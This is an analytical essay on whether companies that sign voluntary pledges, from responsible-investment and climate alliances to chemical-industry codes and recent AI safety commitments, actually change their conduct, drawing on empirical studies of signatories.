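Foreign companies may need officials' goodwill more than local ones do. The "liability of foreignness" refers to the extra costs that a company bears in an overseas market and its local rivals do not. Zaheer (1995), in *Overcoming the Liability of Foreignness*, looked for it in 24 currency trading rooms that large Western and Japanese banks ran in New York and Tokyo. The results supported the idea of a handicap, even though currency trading is one of the most international businesses. Eden and Miller (2004) compare the idea with earlier work by the economist Stephen Hymer, who wrote of "the stigma of being foreign". Signing a local pledge might reduce the stigma, but it would not reduce other costs, such as those that come from distance.

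*CSR-Based Political Legitimacy Strategy* (Zhao, 2012) examines how companies in China and Russia use social responsibility to win acceptance from the state, which controls much of what they need. *The Political Dimension of Doing Good* (SKOLKOVO Institute for Emerging Market Studies, 2011), which appears to be an earlier version of the study, covers 660 companies, including large foreign ones from six rich countries. It sorts 1,097 descriptions of dealings with the state, taken from the companies' social responsibility reports, into four strategies. A company could try to change a policy, win business from an existing one, give the state new ways of solving a problem, or add money and effort to the ways it already had.

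Foreign companies stood out for offering new solutions. Coca-Cola, for example, worked with the Chinese government on a recycling scheme, and IBM designed an education programme that several countries built into their school reforms. Of the companies that reported dealings with the state, only 17 percent of the foreign ones described earning money from the state through such work, compared with 55 percent of Chinese state-owned companies and 83 percent of Russian companies.

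Foreign companies were about as active as Chinese companies in giving to conventional good causes, and less active than Russian ones. One might expect them to give more than local companies if they were mainly making up for being outsiders. They seem instead to have offered expertise that local firms lacked. The New Delhi commitments fit this pattern, since AI companies promised Indian officials data on how people use AI systems, which only the companies hold.

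This evidence comes from reports that companies chose to publish. A company that won a permit by paying for a school would be unlikely to disclose it, so the reports probably understate how much firms expected in return.

### Funds that signed and did not change

Joining the PRI requires a declaration from a senior executive, an annual fee and a yearly report. The PRI introduced minimum requirements in 2018 and first removed signatories for failing to meet them in September 2020.

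In *Analyzing Active Managers’ Commitment to ESG*, Kim and Yoon (2021) followed 448 American mutual funds from 86 management companies that signed. They found that quarterly flows of client money into a fund rose by 4.9 percent of its assets in the six quarters after signing. For a fund with $100 million, that compounds to about $33 million. At the sample's average fee of 1.04 percent a year, the management company would earn roughly $340,000 more a year.

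The researchers then looked for changes in what the funds held. They took company ratings on environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct from three commercial agencies and averaged each agency's scores across each fund's holdings. On one agency's scale of 0 to 10, the average fund's score fell by 0.04 after signing, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other two agencies' scores did not improve either. Funds did not buy more high-scoring shares or sell more low-scoring ones, and on social issues they voted with companies' managers more often than before. The only funds to improve were "quant" funds, which choose shares by formula, and their improvement was slight. Signatories had not been better than other funds before they signed, so a strong starting record does not explain the lack of improvement.

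Kim and Yoon's estimate of the inflow may be too high. They compare it with Hartzmark and Sussman's 2019 study of sustainability ratings for funds, in which the top-rated funds gained only about 1.1 percent a quarter more than the bottom-rated ones. They concede that their figure may be larger because their design is weaker. A fund may also sign as part of a wider marketing push that would have brought in some of the money anyway.

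The holdings data also call for caution because they do not cover private conversations, in which fund managers can press companies to improve. The published version, *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon 2023), keeps the main findings but warns that its measures may miss some real effort. The agencies also disagree with one another. The correlation between the fund scores from two of them was only 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Clients can't easily verify funds' claims either. The American inflows suggest that many did not discount these claims, although Ceccarelli, Glossner and Homanen (2022) point out that they might be expected to.

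### The same signature in different countries

In *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022) studied investors worldwide, including pension funds as well as fund managers, from 2003 to 2017. Their sample has 684 signatories. To measure the effect of joining, they matched each signatory with a similar non-signatory and compared the two from three years before signing to three years after. The results, given in standard deviations (a measure of how widely investors vary), differed sharply between the United States and everywhere else.

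| | American signatories | Signatories elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ESG score compared with non-signatories | No better | 13% of a standard deviation higher |
| Change in ESG score after joining | No improvement | Up 14% of a standard deviation |
| Client money after joining | Inflows up 9% of a standard deviation | No similar gain |

The gains outside the United States are modest. An increase of 0.13 standard deviations would move the median investor from about 50th to 45th place out of 100.

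Signing brought in money where investors did not change their behavior, but brought no similar gain where they did. American investors were also more likely to join after poor returns, when they most needed new clients. American signatories that reported no use of ESG factors had scores 26 percent of a standard deviation below those of investors that had never signed. This resembles the earlier case where a pledge that is easy to make and that nobody checks attracts careless signatories.

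Besides reputation, Gibson Brandon and colleagues consider legal uncertainty as an explanation for the American results. American regulators have changed their minds about whether managers of other people's money may take ESG factors into account. After Britain's Law Commission, an official advisory body, clarified in 2013 that they may, British signatories improved their scores relative to British non-signatories. Some American signatories may therefore have meant to keep their pledge but held back because of legal advice.

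Reputation and market access overlap here. Gibson Brandon and colleagues suggest that membership became a practical requirement for winning business from many clients. A fund manager who signs because a pension fund will meet only signatories has much the same motive as the Chinese factories that adopted ISO 14001 for their foreign buyers.

### Reporting the harmless parts

A company can keep a promise to publish information and still mislead people by choosing what to publish. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied this in 4,750 listed companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. In an earlier version of the paper, Marquis and Toffel explain their measure with an imaginary railway company that causes 27 kinds of pollution. It publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81 percent, but those 22 account for only 51 percent of its environmental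 damage. The difference, 0.30, is its selective disclosure score. A positive score means the company mostly disclosed its less harmful pollution.

In the earlier version, companies whose environmental damage was one standard deviation greater had selective disclosure scores nearly half a standard deviation lower, even though they had more to hide. The difference was larger in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties. Marquis and Toffel argue that activists already watch heavy polluters closely, so these companies expect to be caught if they disclose selectively. Companies that also listed their shares on a foreign stock exchange had lower scores too, averaging -0.106 compared with -0.051 for the rest.

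Differences between industries may explain part of the pattern. Most of a cement maker's damage comes from greenhouse gases, so it can get a good score by publishing that one figure. The researchers adjusted for each company's main industry, which corrects some of this problem but perhaps not all of it.

AI developers could disclose selectively in the same way, by publishing many reassuring test results and leaving out the few that matter most. The Paris Call allows this, because it asks signatories to publish only non-sensitive results. A developer may have good security reasons for withholding a finding about cyberattacks, for example, but outsiders could not tell whether it was really trying to avoid bad publicity.

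### Signing beside heads of government

A summit brings more publicity than most companies could get on their own. About 50 people, including heads of government and leaders of the major AI laboratories, joined the Paris talks in person or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that heads of state and government signed for the countries and senior executives for the companies. Signing alongside a president probably did more for the reputations of smaller companies such as Domyn and Synthesia than for Microsoft's.

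The companies also benefited from the text itself. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories call responsible AI development and the adoption of reliable AI systems "unprecedented drivers of economic, scientific, and social progress". National leaders thus endorsed the claim that countries benefit from adopting what these companies sell. In return, officials got to include well-known companies in their announcement.

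Companies have said little in public about why they signed. The closest they come to an explanation is the opening of the declaration, also published by the Élysée, in which the signatories affirm a shared interest and common responsibility in building AI that is safe, useful and widely available. Governments and companies all signed the same sentence, so we can't use it to tell one company's motives from another's. OpenAI's welcome for the Dumfries House Principles is no more informative about its motives.

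Some of the publicity was unfavourable. Stanciuc's report on the signing put CeSIA's complaint about the Call in its headline. When reporters point out that a pledge is weak, a company can gain less by signing it.

Refusing can also build a reputation. Meta probably pleased people who think Europe regulates too much, including some investors, engineers and American officials, when it publicly rejected the GPAI code. A company that cares about its image may therefore sign or refuse, depending on whose opinion it values.

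### A public promise can backfire

A signature that takes little effort may still have value, because it can embarrass the company later. Spence's paper contains the beginnings of this argument. Job applicants appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, so employers have to rely on signals that take money or effort to acquire. More prominent players have a reputation to protect. A large AI developer signs many pledges before much the same audiences, and if it breaks one, people have reason to doubt the next.

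Suppose again that a signature is worth 10, and that a careless firm would lose 50 if someone exposed it for ignoring its promise. It will sign only if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 20 percent. If the pledge is worded so loosely that the firm would lose only 15, it will sign as long as it thinks the chance is below about 67 percent. Loose wording also makes a breach harder to prove, which lowers the chance of exposure.

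The environmental disclosure study supports the argument, since companies under closer scrutiny gave a fairer picture of themselves. The history of the PRI gives it less support. The PRI removed its first signatories fourteen years after its launch, a few months after the financial press had covered Kim and Yoon's findings. Their study reported averages across hundreds of funds, so it damaged the scheme's reputation more than that of any particular signatory. Critics have also accused some members of the UN Global Compact of "bluewashing", or using the UN's name to distract from bad conduct.

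AI developers are easier to watch than the signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), who numbered nearly 4,000 by the end of 2021. A journalist could check every large AI developer in a few days, provided their promises were specific enough. Anyone can see whether a company published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but the Paris promise on outside evaluation is too hedged to check in much detail.

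A company that mainly feared embarrassment would sign vague pledges readily and hesitate over specific ones. Meta's record fits this only in part. It refused to sign the detailed GPAI code, but it made a checkable promise in Seoul and is not among the signatories of the vague Paris Call.

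## What do firms do when their home government objects?

American AI companies have kept signing foreign pledges while their government criticised such efforts. Most of the largest international banks, however, left a UN-backed climate pledge once American officials turned against its members, who faced investigations and the threat of losing business. The AI companies have mostly heard complaints about foreign governments, and these complaints do very little harm to a signatory.

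A penalty at home makes a signature more informative. Suppose that, before any penalty, signing a pledge has a net benefit of 3 to one firm and 12 to another. Both sign, and outsiders learn only that each expects to gain something. If the home government then imposes a penalty of 8 on signatories, the first firm withdraws and the second stays, so outsiders know that the second values the pledge at more than 8. They still don't know why, since it may care a great deal about safety or may just have a large business in Europe.

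### American pressure since 2025

The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee has challenged the EU's online-content codes by subpoenaing the companies that signed them. In a press release on the documents, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), the majority counts more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020 in which it says the Commission pressed platforms to change their worldwide rules. It mainly blames the Commission, though it also accuses the platforms of censoring true information. A company that joins the task force of a foreign code now has to assume that Congress may publish the company's notes of the meetings.

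The FTC went further and raised the possibility of legal action. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent letters to more than a dozen companies on 21 August 2025 (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025, *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*). In the published text, Ferguson argues that obeying a foreign government could break the American ban on unfair or deceptive practices in several ways. A company that promises customers secure messages and then weakens its encryption to satisfy the British government may be deceiving them, and may deceive them further if it hides the reason. A company that applies a foreign speech law to people in the United States may be treating them unfairly. Ferguson gave the companies a week to arrange a meeting.

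In the letter, Ferguson also criticized the mechanism behind the Brussels effect. He worried that companies would simplify their work by applying one policy everywhere, even where the foreign government had not technically asked for it. If courts accepted his legal theory, a platform that ran a single global version to save money would risk an American lawsuit, and keeping two versions would look cheaper.

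Every example in the letter is a binding law or an order issued under one, including the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Ferguson did not mention voluntary pledges. But the warning also covers "expected demands," which could apply to a platform that changes its rules because officials hinted that it should, as the disinformation code's signatories may have done. The warning is much less relevant to AI safety pledges, because testing a model for dangerous capabilities does not weaken encryption or remove anyone's posts.

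The administration's criticism of the GPAI code was even milder toward signatories. As Bertuzzi reported, it accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That treated the companies as victims, so they could sign without defying anyone in Washington.

On 20 February 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said at the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). But the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", a framing that MeriTalk noted matched the administration's own positions. Kratsios was objecting to rules made by international bodies, whereas companies' own promises are close to what the administration prefers.

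Four large American companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the whole GPAI code, and none had left it by September 2026, more than a year after the FTC's letters. All four and Meta also signed in New Delhi. They had commercial reasons to be on good terms with their hosts, since many AI companies announced deals with Indian firms that week, according to Perrigo. We can't tell from this how they would react to a penalty, because the administration did not impose one.

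### Signing at home and signing in Paris

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a pledge at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mascellino (2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a name that reflects President Trump's preferred term for AI.

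The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. The first is monitoring each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

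President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. Its text refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts it with the EU's rules, under which the same companies face fines of up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

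The Paris Call followed six weeks later. The table compares the two lists with the recipients of the FTC's letters. CyberInsider's *FTC warns tech giants against enabling foreign censorship and surveillance* names thirteen of those recipients.

| Company | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 | FTC letter, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Not named |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Not named |
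| Google | Signed | Absent | Recipient, through Alphabet |
| Meta | Signed | Absent | Recipient |
| xAI | Signed | Absent | Recipient, through X |
| Nvidia | Signed | Absent | Not named |
| Microsoft | Absent | Signed | Recipient |
| Amazon | Absent | Absent | Recipient |

Only two of the six companies that signed at home also signed in Paris. Of the five whose groups had received an FTC letter, only Microsoft signed in Paris, compared with two of the other three. These figures are not enough to show that the letters deterred companies. The letters were fifteen months old by the time of the Paris pledge and concerned speech and encryption, and Google and Meta had signed a foreign pledge in New Delhi in the meantime. The FTC also wrote mostly to companies that run social networks, messaging services and cloud systems, which differ from Anthropic and OpenAI in many other ways.

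The companies' view of outside checks does not explain the gap either, since Google, Meta and xAI accepted an independent external assessment at the White House, in firmer language than the Paris text uses. They may object more to publishing the results. Under the White House accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, whereas the Paris signatories promised to publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format.

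The version of the Paris Call that the Élysée published is also much closer to the "global governance" that Kratsios rejected than the New Delhi commitments were. It builds on earlier international efforts, including the G7's Hiroshima process and a UN Security Council meeting on AI. A company that had just earned some goodwill at the White House and wanted to please the administration could reasonably have been more cautious about Paris. However, there is no public evidence that officials asked any company to stay away, and the US Treasury secretary took part in the Paris talks.

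If signing hurt firms politically, Anthropic and Microsoft are the most interesting cases. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman of Trump's supporters, which could mean that Anthropic had little goodwill left to lose or that it had more to fear than the others. Microsoft signed despite having received the FTC's warning.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In April 2021, the United Nations Environment Programme's finance arm convened the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with 43 banks, and membership eventually passed 140. Members pledged to cut the emissions linked to their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, and to set targets for 2030 or sooner, starting with the most polluting sectors. Each bank set its own targets, and the UN could not fine a bank that missed them.

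American opposition began well before Trump's second term. In October 2022, attorneys general from 19 states demanded documents about the Net-Zero Banking Alliance from the six largest American banks. Texas had already passed a law restricting public contracts with financial companies that it considered to be boycotting energy producers. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had conspired to reduce coal production. The banks were not defendants, but the same argument, that competitors pursuing a shared climate goal form an illegal cartel, could easily have been used against them. Goldman Sachs left the alliance nine days after the suit was filed.

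| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase leave, and large Canadian banks begin to follow |
| March 2025 | Japan's three largest banking groups leave |
| April 2025 | Remaining members loosen the requirement to align with 1.5°C of warming |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
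| 27 August 2025 | The alliance pauses its work and asks members to vote on ending membership |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance closes as a membership body, leaving its guidance for any bank to use |

All six of the largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between Trump's election and inauguration. They were probably reacting both to what the states had already done and to what they expected from the new administration.

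It is harder to explain the departures of the Canadian, Japanese and British banks by pressure at home, because their own governments had not campaigned against the alliance. These banks had businesses in the United States, so the threat to them came from a foreign market. In the accounting used here, that threat reduced M, the gain from market access, and did not raise H, the penalty from the home government. Earlier departures also encouraged later ones. When Barclays left, it said that the alliance no longer had enough members to support its work, since most of the global banks had gone.

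Leaving a pledge may not end government scrutiny. The Governance & Accountability Institute's *Going After the Gatekeepers* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 16 states questioned the four largest accounting firms about their ties to several sustainability bodies, including a different net-zero alliance that had shut down in January 2026. A firm that expects questions about its membership even if it leaves has less reason to leave, though it may become more reluctant to join another pledge.

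### Had the members changed their lending?

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tested whether banks changed their lending after making climate commitments. It used official records of bank lending in 19 European countries to compare committed banks with others, before and after the commitments.

The comparison group matters because lending to polluting industries can fall for reasons unrelated to a pledge. Suppose a steelmaker owes €100 million to a bank that joined the pledge and €100 million to one that did not. If both loans fall to €90 million, perhaps because the steelmaker is investing less, the member has cut its lending by 10 percent but the pledge has probably achieved nothing. If the member's loan falls to €80 million while the other falls to €90 million, the extra €10 million reduction may be the effect of the pledge.

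Committed banks reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted, but no more than banks without commitments did. The estimates rule out an extra cut of more than 2.6 percent, or €2.6 million on a €100 million loan. Committed banks also did not charge polluting borrowers relatively more.

The study also found that companies were no more likely to set climate targets after their bank had set one. It therefore found no sign of the change that a bank might reasonably hope to bring about by continuing to lend to a polluter. The banks' image did improve, as their ESG ratings rose after they committed. The banks that joined tended to be the largest and the most exposed to polluting industries, much like the firms that joined the older American environmental programmes.

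The study covers only lending in Europe, so it does not show what the American banks did at home. It also leaves out the bonds that large banks help oil and gas companies sell. The commitments were only a few years old, and most of their targets fall due in 2030, but a bank that intended to meet a 2030 target would normally have needed to start already.

### An empty pledge or a real cost?

The pledge may have been empty, and members may have left as soon as it stopped being good publicity. The banks may also have meant it but left because staying would have had consequences that no sensible company would accept. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both.

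Suppose membership brings a bank $5 million a year in reputation and costs it only $1 million in staff time, because it has not changed its lending. If membership also creates a 10 percent chance of losing state business worth $100 million, the expected loss is $10 million, and the bank leaves even though the pledge had little effect on its business. A bank that had already given up $50 million in profitable loans for the sake of the climate would presumably have valued the goal more, and might have stayed.

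The lending study is good evidence for the first half of this account. It also weakens the officials' complaint, at least in Europe, that the alliance was depriving energy companies of credit. However, American antitrust law can punish an agreement between competitors even if the agreement fails.

What banks did with their own targets after leaving reveals more than the exit itself, because the membership list doesn't show which departing banks still planned to pursue their goals. Several American banks said that they would keep working towards their climate goals alone. A bank that does this avoids the legal risk of belonging to a group but keeps the substance of its promise, however much or little that was. By contrast, about ten weeks after leaving, Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 goal and its 2030 targets for the companies it finances.

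More than 100 banks never left, but many of them did little business in the United States, so they had little to lose by staying. We learn about as little from their staying as from a signature in 2021, or from most AI signatures so far. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris when the worst they could clearly expect was official displeasure. We would learn much more from whether they stayed after an American official opened an investigation into the signatories.

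## Did signatories of environmental and sustainability pledges behave better?

Some signatories did, mostly in programmes where outsiders checked their work or a regulator was already pressing them to change. Where companies only reported on themselves, signatories usually did no better than other firms, and did worse on some measures. Since 1987, American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their releases every year, and inspectors record which plants break the law. Researchers can use these records to study the older programmes, but nobody keeps comparable records on AI developers.

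### The chemical industry's promise

American public opinion turned against the chemical industry in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

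The American version had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. One code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide how much to reduce, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each year companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. No outsider checked these assessments, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, since it often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

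King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry, using the toxic release reports of 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that figure.

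The firms that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than others in their line of business. When King and Lenox allowed for these differences, members still improved more slowly than non-members. They then compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between firms, and found no significant effect in either direction. But that test relies only on firms that joined or left after 1990, and there were few. Membership among the firms they studied grew from 130 to 160 in six years.

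The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the cuts sped up among non-members, while members continued at about their previous rate. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to the firms outside it. If so, the comparison counts some of the programme's benefit against it, because the programme also led non-members to pollute less. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

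The result has other weaknesses. Members may have reported their releases more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The codes also covered accidents, worker safety and transport, and members could have improved in those areas without releasing fewer chemicals.

By 2002 the industry was replying that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. In 2005 it brought in outside monitoring for Responsible Care itself. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, describe a later study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), which found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. This is the closest thing to a direct test of outside checks, because the industry and the programme stayed the same while the checking changed. The test is imperfect because other things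 also changed between the 1990s and 2005, including which firms belonged.

### Certified plants and clean air law

ISO 14001 sets requirements for plants similar to those of Responsible Care, but an outside auditor usually certifies the plant and returns every year. Setting up the system and paying for the first audit can cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash 2005) examined whether certified plants broke the law less. Of the 3,709 American plants in the sample, 151 had a certificate by December 2001. The study measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each plant as violating clean air rules.

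Plants choose whether to seek certification, so the researchers first estimated how likely each plant was to join, given its size, its pollution, its past violations, how often inspectors visited and its state's laws. They then compared the later records of certified and uncertified plants, correcting for whatever had made some more likely to join.

The correction works best with a variable that affects whether a plant joins but has no other effect on whether it obeys the law. Potoski and Prakash used the amount of pollution, reasoning that American clean air rules mostly regulate equipment and paperwork, not how much a plant emits. That is debatable, because a plant that pollutes more may also be harder to run and so more likely to break a rule. They report that their results held without this variable, but the correction then depends on an assumption about how the unmeasured differences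 between plants are distributed.

One study of 3,709 plants estimated that certification cut the time a plant spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The simple averages differ by only about four days a year, with certified plants in violation 11.4 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent. Together, these figures imply that the certified plants would have been in violation more than 18 percent of the time without their certificates, far more than the plants that never joined. That is possible, since the plants that joined tended to have middling records and more inspections, but it means that most of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical correction for differences between the two groups. Even the simple averages are doubtful, because the study also gives 11.4 percent as the average for all the plants, which is too low if the 96 percent without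 certificates averaged 12.5.

Another weakness is that a plant that received its certificate late in 2001 counts as certified, although most of the violations in the data would have come earlier.

Other research on ISO 14001 is mixed. Berliner and Prakash list studies that found lower emissions at certified American firms and better self-reported compliance at certified Mexican plants. They also list one that found some evidence of no effect on environmental performance, and a 2003 study by Dahlström and colleagues that found no better regulatory records at British sites with ISO 14001 or a similar European certificate. In their 2006 book *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski conclude that members on average pollute less and comply better, though the value of the label varies by place.

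The results might vary so much partly because certified companies adjust their compliance to their customers, as Christmann and Taylor found in China. An annual audit therefore left companies a good deal of discretion, and a company whose customers never checked could do less. Christmann and Taylor compared only certified companies, so their study can't show whether certification improved any company's behavior.

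### Cheap improvements and costly ones

The UN Global Compact does not verify its members' yearly reports. Until the rules changed in 2009, a new member could go four years without reporting before the Compact removed it. Georg Kell, then the Compact's executive director, said in 2010 that it had deliberately kept the entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join, talk to others and improve.

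Berliner and Prakash tested this idea on 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which only 42 were members. They used a commercial agency's ratings, which list "strengths" and "concerns" separately. A company could earn a strength for having a recycling programme or a human rights policy, whether or not it worked. Concerns covered problems such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions or a labour scandal, which cost much more to fix than a strength costs to earn. Earlier research had found that the environmental concerns in these ratings matched measured pollution, but the strengths did not.

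The companies that joined already had more strengths and more concerns than others. To separate that difference from the effect of joining, Berliner and Prakash compared the change in members' ratings after joining with the change in other companies' ratings over the same years. They repeated the comparison with five similar non-members for each member. They also tried to isolate the part of joining that was unrelated to a company's own conduct by predicting membership from the number of companies in the same sector that had joined the year before, in the United States and in seven other countries. The table gives the change after joining in standard deviations, and a rise in concerns means that a company got worse.

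| Comparison | Strengths | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Members against all other companies | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| Members against companies of similar size and profit | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| The same, with matches from the same sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |
| Membership predicted from other companies in the sector | +5.08 | +3.53 |

The estimates in the last row are suspiciously large. The method assumes that the Compact's popularity in a sector affects a company's conduct only by making the company more likely to join. But a scandal could both push many firms in a sector to join and add to their concerns, which would inflate the estimates. The matched comparisons are easier to believe, and they also show members getting worse on the costly problems.

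Journalists and raters may also look harder at a company once it has signed a UN pledge, and so find problems that were there all along. About 83 percent of the yearly ratings listed no concerns, either because the company had no problems or because nobody had looked closely. Berliner and Prakash allowed for both possibilities in a further model, and members still had more concerns, although the statistical evidence was weaker. Because there were so few members, the study is better evidence that the Compact failed to improve them than that it made them worse.

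Simpler studies have found more favorable results for the Compact. Bernhagen and Mitchell (2010) found that, among the world's 2,000 largest companies, members were more likely to have human rights policies and to appear on a list of the most sustainable firms. But they did not correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join, and a written policy is the kind of easy improvement that Berliner and Prakash also found.

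### Who keeps a promise to police itself?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had promised regulators to police themselves. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep the promise. Plants were more likely to keep it when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, a strategy+business summary of their earlier working paper, reports that self-policing can help firms with good records but is unlikely to help those with a history of violations.

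Threatening a law may persuade more firms to sign, but the additional signatories may be the least willing to change. Regular inspection seems to help where a one-off threat does not, perhaps because a company that expects inspectors gains from finding its own violations first.

The finding about poor compliers seems to conflict with the ISO 14001 study. When Potoski and Prakash looked only at plants with perfect past records, the estimated benefit of certification fell from 7.7 to 6.5 percentage points, suggesting that plants with blemished records gained more. The difference is small, and the two studies may not conflict, since certified plants pay outsiders to look for faults while self-policing plants rely on their own managers. The plants most likely to seek certification also had middling records, and those that were always in violation seldom joined.

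### Newer evidence from China

Much of the recent work concerns sustainability reporting, in which a company promises to describe its conduct by an international standard. Liu, Abdullah and Hamzah (2026), in *Application of International Sustainability Standards for Corporate Disclosure in China*, reviewed 46 studies, 36 of them on the Global Reporting Initiative's standards, the most widely used set. They call adoption substantive if a company's reports match its performance, and symbolic if selective compliance creates a gap between the two.

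Only four of the studies the review lists on why companies adopt a standard tested whether adoption was substantive or symbolic. Most of the others assumed that companies follow the standards they cite or did not discuss the matter. A 2017 study by Marquis and colleagues, covering 2009 to 2013, linked foreign stakeholders to substantive adoption and found that companies the state had steered towards global standards adopted them symbolically. A 2018 study by Parsa and colleagues, using reports from 2008, also found symbolic adoption under government influence. The review gives State Grid and PetroChina, two of China's largest state-owned companies, as examples.

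Choy (2023) found the opposite, that adoption by state-owned companies between 2017 and 2021 was substantive. The state may have become more demanding by then, or the studies may have measured different things. Ates (2023) found that companies with better sustainability ratings were more likely to adopt the standard in substance. This could easily be a selection effect, since a company with a good record has little to hide when it reports properly.

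Liu and colleagues conclude that companies' own interests drive substantive adoption and that markets have rewarded it. The first claim is plausible, but the second is hard to judge because so few studies have checked which companies meant what they published. For most of the standards, researchers have studied why companies adopt them far more often than what adoption changes.

### What goes with real change

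In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King concludes from this research that effective programmes have campaigners or a threat of regulation to discipline members, an impartial way of judging compliance, and forums where members can revise the rules. The programmes with measured results fit the first two criteria fairly well, with some exceptions.

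The table includes two American government programmes, the EPA's 33/50 and a climate programme in which electricity companies promised to cut their emissions.

| Programme | Who checked members | Members compared with other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | Themselves | No better, possibly slower to improve |
| Responsible Care, after 2005 | Outside monitors | Polluted less |
| ISO 14001, United States | Usually outside auditors | Fewer violations, mixed results on pollution |
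| ISO 14001, Britain | Usually outside auditors | No better |
| UN Global Compact, United States | Nobody | More policies, worse on costly problems |
| 33/50 | The regulator, through public release figures | Larger cuts in one study, disputed by another |
| Climate promises by electricity companies | No outside auditor | No larger cuts in carbon dioxide |

Outside auditing has the best evidence of any feature, mainly from what happened when Responsible Care adopted it. The British result shows that it does not always work. ISO 14001 covers only the management system, so a certified plant can still break the law. Companies also pay for their own certification, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient.

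Public data on their toxic releases did not make members of Responsible Care improve faster, but it allowed King and Lenox to show that the programme was not working. According to a later federal government report, their research played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. That took years in one of the most closely measured industries in the world, and King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others.

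A credible regulator can also make up for a weak programme. Companies in the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to assess one another's plants. It has twice passed its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox report another scholar's judgement that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had the unusual advantages of few members and regulation that limited competition between them.

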